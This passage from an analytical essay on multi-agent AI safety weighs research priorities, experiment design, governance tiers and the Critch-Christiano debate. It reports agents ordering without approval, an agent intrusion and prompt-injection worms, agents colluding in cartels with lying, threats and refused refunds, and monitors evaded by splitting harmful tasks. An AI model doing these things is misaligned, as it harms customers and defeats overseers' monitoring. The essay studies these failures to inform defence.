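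Part of the difficulty is that several agents may each have been able to prevent the harm. Ye and colleagues define a "decisive error" as a step in a failed run where a different action would have led to success. The pharmacy's lost kidney warning involved at least two, because the front-desk agent could have reported the illness and the editing agent could have kept the warning. Someone who looks only at the last step will blame the editing agent. A decisive error also need not be a flaw, since an agent can make one while acting sensibly on what it knows.

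Automated tools don't reliably identify which agent was responsible for a failure. On a benchmark of failed group tasks, the best model that Ye and colleagues tested identified the responsible agent in 61% of cases and the exact step in 33%.

The attack on Hugging Face ended with exposed credentials and unauthorised commands, as many human break-ins do. The titles of the two companies' accounts, which Wu and colleagues cite, suggest different kinds of event. Hugging Face's refers to an "agent intrusion" and OpenAI's to "misaligned models". Neither label covers the message board, which let one agent's discoveries guide others after that agent had stopped running.

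Defenders who rely on a familiar label can also focus on the wrong place. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) discusses self-spreading instructions alongside research on prompt injection, and the last step of the attack is an injection. But the paper also reports that letting an agent read something can be more dangerous than letting it write, the reverse of what security engineers traditionally assume when they protect data from tampering. A company that relied on its existing rules for prompt injection or file access might leave the more dangerous read access open.

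To tell whether a failure is a known single-agent vulnerability, a tester has to check whether the earlier steps would have happened without the other agents. Showing that the last agent would do the same when given the same input is not enough, because the other agents may have created that input. In the opinion groups, for example, they created the majority that the last agent responds to.

### A minimum experiment for a new failure

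Suppose a company discovers that its team of purchasing agents places orders without approval in 30% of runs. Five steps would do most of the work of separating the two views:

1. Run the team with and without the suspected trigger, such as a misleading file or a conflict between instructions. If the failure occurs equally often in both conditions, the trigger isn't the cause.
2. Give the whole task to each model in the team, working alone with all the information and the same total budget. If the team chooses the best of several drafts, the lone agent should do so too.
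3. Give a lone agent only the facts that reached the team's final decision-maker, without the other agents' opinions or requests.
4. Test each agent with scripted messages, and write down a forecast for the team before running it.
5. Repair the agents without changing their connections. Then restore the original agents and change the connections instead.

In every step, the company should record refusals separately and check whether the work still gets done.

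The second and third steps address the cause. If the lone agent with all the information also fails in about 30% of runs, the team has inherited the failure. If it fails in only 10%, interaction or the division of work has amplified a weakness. If it almost never fails with all the information but often fails when given only the facts that reached the decision-maker, lost information is the likely explanation. If it does well in both conditions, the other agents' opinions, requests or reactions probably matter. The fourth and fifth steps correspond to the prediction and remedy tests.

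A few runs per condition are not enough. The company would need about 140 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 15% at the usual significance threshold, and about 40 to detect a rise from 20% to 50%.

Wang and Mannby come close to this design, because they also tested each model alone, an equal reader, and a store without forgeries. In their own program, they could give the sub-agent exactly the same question as an agent working alone. They could not do this in Claude Code or Codex, where the orchestrator writes the sub-agent's instructions. They report no advance forecast and no comparison with equal token budgets.

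The company also has to test its actual system because the researchers' results varied with the type of document and the program used. When they repeated the experiment with three other kinds of document, including a laboratory notebook and a policy archive, harmful revisions occurred in none of 59 trials without delegation and 32 of 60 with it. But the attack did not work in a code repository, where an agent could check the claim with a single search. Another forgery, which repeated a false claim across several sources, caused 553 harmful revisions in 900 delegated trials in the researchers' own program and none in 180 trials in Codex.

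## Where safety research effort should go

Some group failures come from flawed agents and others from the way agents interact, so researchers disagree about what to work on next. Some want to make individual agents more robust, some want a separate field that studies groups, and others want to change the environments and institutions agents operate in. Few would abandon any of this work, and the disagreement is mainly about where an extra researcher or dollar would do the most good.

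### Fixing the agents first

Fixing a weakness in one model benefits every system that uses it. Most failures that require an attacker start with a weakness that some agent also shows alone. It is therefore worth improving resistance to injected instructions, the alignment of individual models, and secure design patterns, such as giving each agent only the permissions its job requires.

Another reason is that more reliable agents pass on fewer ordinary errors, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a follow-up funded by the Australian government. They cite Barrak's study of a group with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected few of the errors they received.

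Suppose ten agents work in a chain, each makes an error 2% of the time, and any error spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chain fails with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18.

If a better model halves each agent's error rate from 2% to 1%, the probability that a chain of ten agents fails drops from about 0.18 to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10, without any redesign of the chain.

Improving individual agents helps less when no agent has made a mistake, as when sellers match one another's prices. Even when agents make mistakes, the model may not be the easiest thing to fix. Reid and colleagues quote engineers at GitHub who blamed unreliable handoffs on "missing structure, not model capability".

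They recommend structured handoffs, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing free text. In their example, a contractor asks an assistant to arrange a trip to Sydney. The assistant describes the trip to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the empty fields for departure airport and cabin class would have made the booking agent stop and ask. This repair changes the connection between the agents, but it takes little work. A field for medical conditions might have protected the pharmacy's customer too, if the privacy rules allowed the front-desk agent to fill it in.

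### A separate field for groups

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want a research field devoted to multi-agent security because they doubt that anyone can predict a group's behaviour from its members. *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar case about social welfare, arguing that designers overlook the other agents around each agent and that conflicting incentives or incompatible designs may lead to poor outcomes when agents act together.

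One job for such a field would be to develop better tests. Reid and colleagues explain that groups of agents are hard to test because the number of possible situations grows combinatorially with group size, the agents adapt to one another, and the same starting point can lead to different results. Testers therefore need many runs, and they usually simplify the simulation so much that it may be a poor guide to real use. They also lack data on past failures. Public databases mostly record incidents that made the news, and companies tend not to disclose the subtler failures they find internally.

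Reid and colleagues argue that governance has to target the system instead of its agents. This is too strong as a general rule. They acknowledge that many of the failures they discuss are single-agent failures that spread or grow, and a company can fix some of those by replacing one agent.

A better argument for a separate field is that developers increasingly train agents to work with other agents. Anderson expects different kinds of training to create different problems:

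- Agents trained to take orders from an orchestrator may defer too readily to any group.
- Agents rewarded for their own share of a joint result may claim false credit or hide their work from teammates.
- Agents trained to compete may become exploitative.

Anderson doubts that developers can solve this by adding a model that penalises bad behaviour, because agents that still benefit from the behaviour may learn to hide it. The resulting flaws would be in individual agents, but researchers would have to study groups of agents to understand how training produced them.

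### Changing environments and institutions

Anthropic concludes from its experiments that neither greater intelligence nor individual alignment automatically makes agents coordinate well. All the models it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own motives and that agreement is not proof, but they did not tend to act on this knowledge unless prompted.

People have the same weakness, but institutions compensate for it. For example, courts discount testimony from interested parties, and traders who cheat lose their reputation. Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. It calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, and for new social computing systems designed for participants that can copy and improve themselves.

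One of Anthropic's own experiments gives this conclusion only partial support. Groups of up to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few made it into the game, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided such conflicts, but mostly because each agent stayed out of the others' files. Sonnet 5, the newest model, worked on shared files and still got most of its changes accepted.

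The agents did not coordinate automatically, but a newer model coordinated better in the same environment. Telling the agents which teams to form, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference, and the games were bad in every version. However, instructions about roles are a weak substitute for real institutions, because an agent loses nothing by ignoring them.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues treat safety as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a good result. They propose monitoring, rewarding and penalizing agents while they run, instead of trusting that training has given them the right values. In their market experiment, penalties reduced collusion much more reliably than a written ban did, which is the best evidence for the approach so far.

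A penalty works only if it reaches somebody who cares about it. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and legal liability don't deter agents, because their identities are temporary. A company whose agent gets a bad reputation can delete the agent and start a fresh copy. Penalties therefore have to reach the owner, which requires a reliable record of who owns each agent.

### Who can make the repair

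Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the rules that bind all the agents. The pharmacy chain's system could fall into any tier, depending on whom its agents deal with.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Who can act | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation | That organisation, for every agent and connection | The chain's own agents answer a question |
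| Federated governance | The participants by agreement, or a platform | Each organisation for its own agents; the participants or platform for shared rules and infrastructure | An ordering agent negotiates with a wholesaler's agent under a contract |
| Open environments | No central authority | Each organisation for its own agents; otherwise only collective efforts, such as voluntary standards | An unknown customer's shopping agent contacts the front desk |

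Under singular governance, one company controls all the agents and knows where each came from. It can replace an agent that handles its inputs poorly, require structured handoffs between agents, or stop the whole system. Better fixes for single-agent vulnerabilities are especially useful here because the company can install them on every agent.

Under federated governance, the company can no longer change every agent, and the participants may want different things. Walmart already uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, although people still represent the suppliers. If both sides used agents, neither could retrain the other's agents, but their contract could require common message formats and shared logs. In a marketplace, the platform could watch for collusion that no single seller can see or has a reason to stop.

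In an open environment, nobody can impose such terms on everyone. A company should distrust unknown agents by default, verify what it can and limit what they can access. Some protections, such as a common way to identify agents, depend on public infrastructure that many organisations have to build together.

A company can also change tier without noticing. If a customer sends an agent to a service the company designed for humans, the service becomes part of a multi-agent system that the company doesn't fully control. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, but their tiers help governments find problems that no company can solve alone.

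### An older version of the dispute

Researchers were arguing about these priorities before today's agents existed. In 2020, Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* scored ten research areas by how much they would help prevent catastrophes comparable to human extinction and by how neglected they were. Critch called the scores entirely subjective. The table shows his scores, out of 10, for six of the areas.

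| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Training several agents together by reward | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Understanding how models reach decisions | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Algorithms for collective decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Critch argued that companies would pay for robustness and preference learning anyway, because they need them to sell products. He thought extra progress in these areas would mostly help companies release powerful systems sooner, leaving society less time to prepare. He also considered aligning one system with one person inadequate for a world of many people and many systems.

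But he did not favour multi-agent research in general. He gave a low score to research on training several agents together because he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. He gave a much higher score to research on how models reach decisions, although it usually involves only one model.

Critch also calculated that for a million operations to have a 55% chance of all avoiding some disaster, each must have about a 99.99994% chance of avoiding it. If each has a 99.99% chance, the chance that all of them avoid it is practically zero. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be for copies of one model.

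In 2021, Critch described a future in which AI chief executives run competing companies. Each consults its board regularly at first, but the boards then tell their AI executives to consult them less because the meetings slow the companies down. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they fail to agree, and the companies gradually stop serving human needs. Critch concluded that an additional researcher should work on bargaining and cooperation between such companies instead of making alignment easier.

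Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that these AI executives were misaligned in the ordinary sense. They kept their boards happy with individual decisions while drifting away from what the boards really wanted, which is what alignment research tries to prevent. A well-aligned executive would explain the danger to its board and help the board avoid it.

Christiano also doubted that companies would lose much by looking after people. Suppose investors on average save 99% of their income and one saves only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that this investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is smaller still, because the investor keeps

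10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of the original share. Critch agreed that supporting people would cost little in the long run, but feared that ruthless companies would gain a decisive advantage early on.

Critch and Christiano each made concessions that narrow their disagreement. Critch called work on single systems "a good first step" and accepted that cheaper alignment would make companies less tempted to sacrifice it. He said he would change his mind about where extra researchers should go if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano accepted that an aligned system may still bargain badly, and counted improving institutions among the most important things anyone could do. But he expected coordination between aligned systems to resemble coordination between people, so he preferred work on existing institutions to most of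 the technical research Critch recommended.

Later evidence gives each of them some support. In the pricing experiments, each seller served its employer well and customers still paid too much, which is the kind of problem Critch expected companies to neglect. But prompt injection remains unsolved even though companies have had strong commercial reasons for years to stop it, so Critch seems to have been too confident that commercial incentives would ensure single-system safety.

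### New, neglected or tractable?

Arguments about priorities often run three questions together: whether a failure is new, whether too few people work on it, and whether more work would help. A simple model shows how they differ. Suppose a problem causes harm *H*, *N* researchers work on it, and each doubling of their number prevents a fraction *c* of that harm. The benefit of one more researcher is then proportional to

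*cH*/*N*.

Here *N* measures neglect and *c* measures tractability. Suppose, for illustration, that prompt injection does ten times as much harm as collusion but has 1,000 researchers, while collusion has 50. If *c* is the same for both, an extra researcher does twice as much good on collusion (1/50, compared with 10/1,000). If collusion is less than half as tractable, the extra researcher does more good on prompt injection. The formula doesn't include a problem's age. A new problem may have fewer researchers, but then the reason to work on it is that it is neglected.

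Splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking parts is an old trick, but defending against it still requires new system-level work. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that a monitor fails against this trick if it follows agents one at a time, and believes that all monitoring now in use follows agents that way.

No agent could have formed alone the cartels that Claude formed in a simulated business competition, but a change to Claude's training was enough to end them. It also ended the lying, threats and refused refunds that accompanied them. The change may have made Claude less able to resist hostile agents, since part of the omitted training was meant to help with that.

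Still, Anthropic found the cartels only by making agents compete, so a local remedy is no argument against testing groups.

### How much work is under way

Developers' system cards rarely include tests of groups of AI agents. Apart from some basic tests of multi-agent abilities in the Opus 5 card, the only example Anderson knows of is the business competition in which Claude formed cartels. Anderson works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation between AI systems and so has an interest in the subject, but the system cards are public, so anyone can check this claim.

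Public bodies have started to pay attention. Reid and colleagues report that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment backed by more than 30 countries, greatly expanded its coverage of agents. It found that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents fail, and that interactions between agents add risks. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder, published a programme thesis by Obadia (2026) on agents that negotiate and check agreements on people's behalf.

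It is harder to establish how neglected the whole subject is. RadicalxChange's *Reverse Alignment* (2026), an announcement of a public discussion, claims that billions are spent on aligning AI and almost nothing on preparing institutions for it, but cites no figures. Yang and colleagues surveyed 197 works on multi-agent security, so that field at least has a substantial literature. The evidence of neglect is stronger for pre-release testing than for research as a whole.

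Testing is therefore a good place for extra effort. Developers could repeat some of their existing safety tests on a small team of copies of the same agent, with the single-agent results as a control. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in a closed environment with few agents and a limited set of actions, and adding complexity gradually. They also suggest deliberately causing faults, such as a missing sub-agent or contradictory tool results, to see whether the group contains the damage or makes it worse.

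The results would help funders decide what to fund next. If a better model removes the failure in several kinds of team, developers should concentrate on training. If the failure persists, or nobody controls all the agents, the money should go to monitors, handoffs or market rules. Some precautions make sense even before the results are in. Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from another family, because copies of one model may all fail in the same situation.

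It might seem too early to spend much on institutions for agents. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting their agents, except in programming. Many systems that did pass work between agents ran only one at a time and gave it the whole original request.

One reason not to wait, according to Critch, is that governments rarely require what seems technically impossible. A company can therefore resist a rule more easily if the methods for meeting it are ten years away than if they are one year away. For example, a regulator can more easily require every trading agent to have a traceable owner once researchers have shown how to do it.
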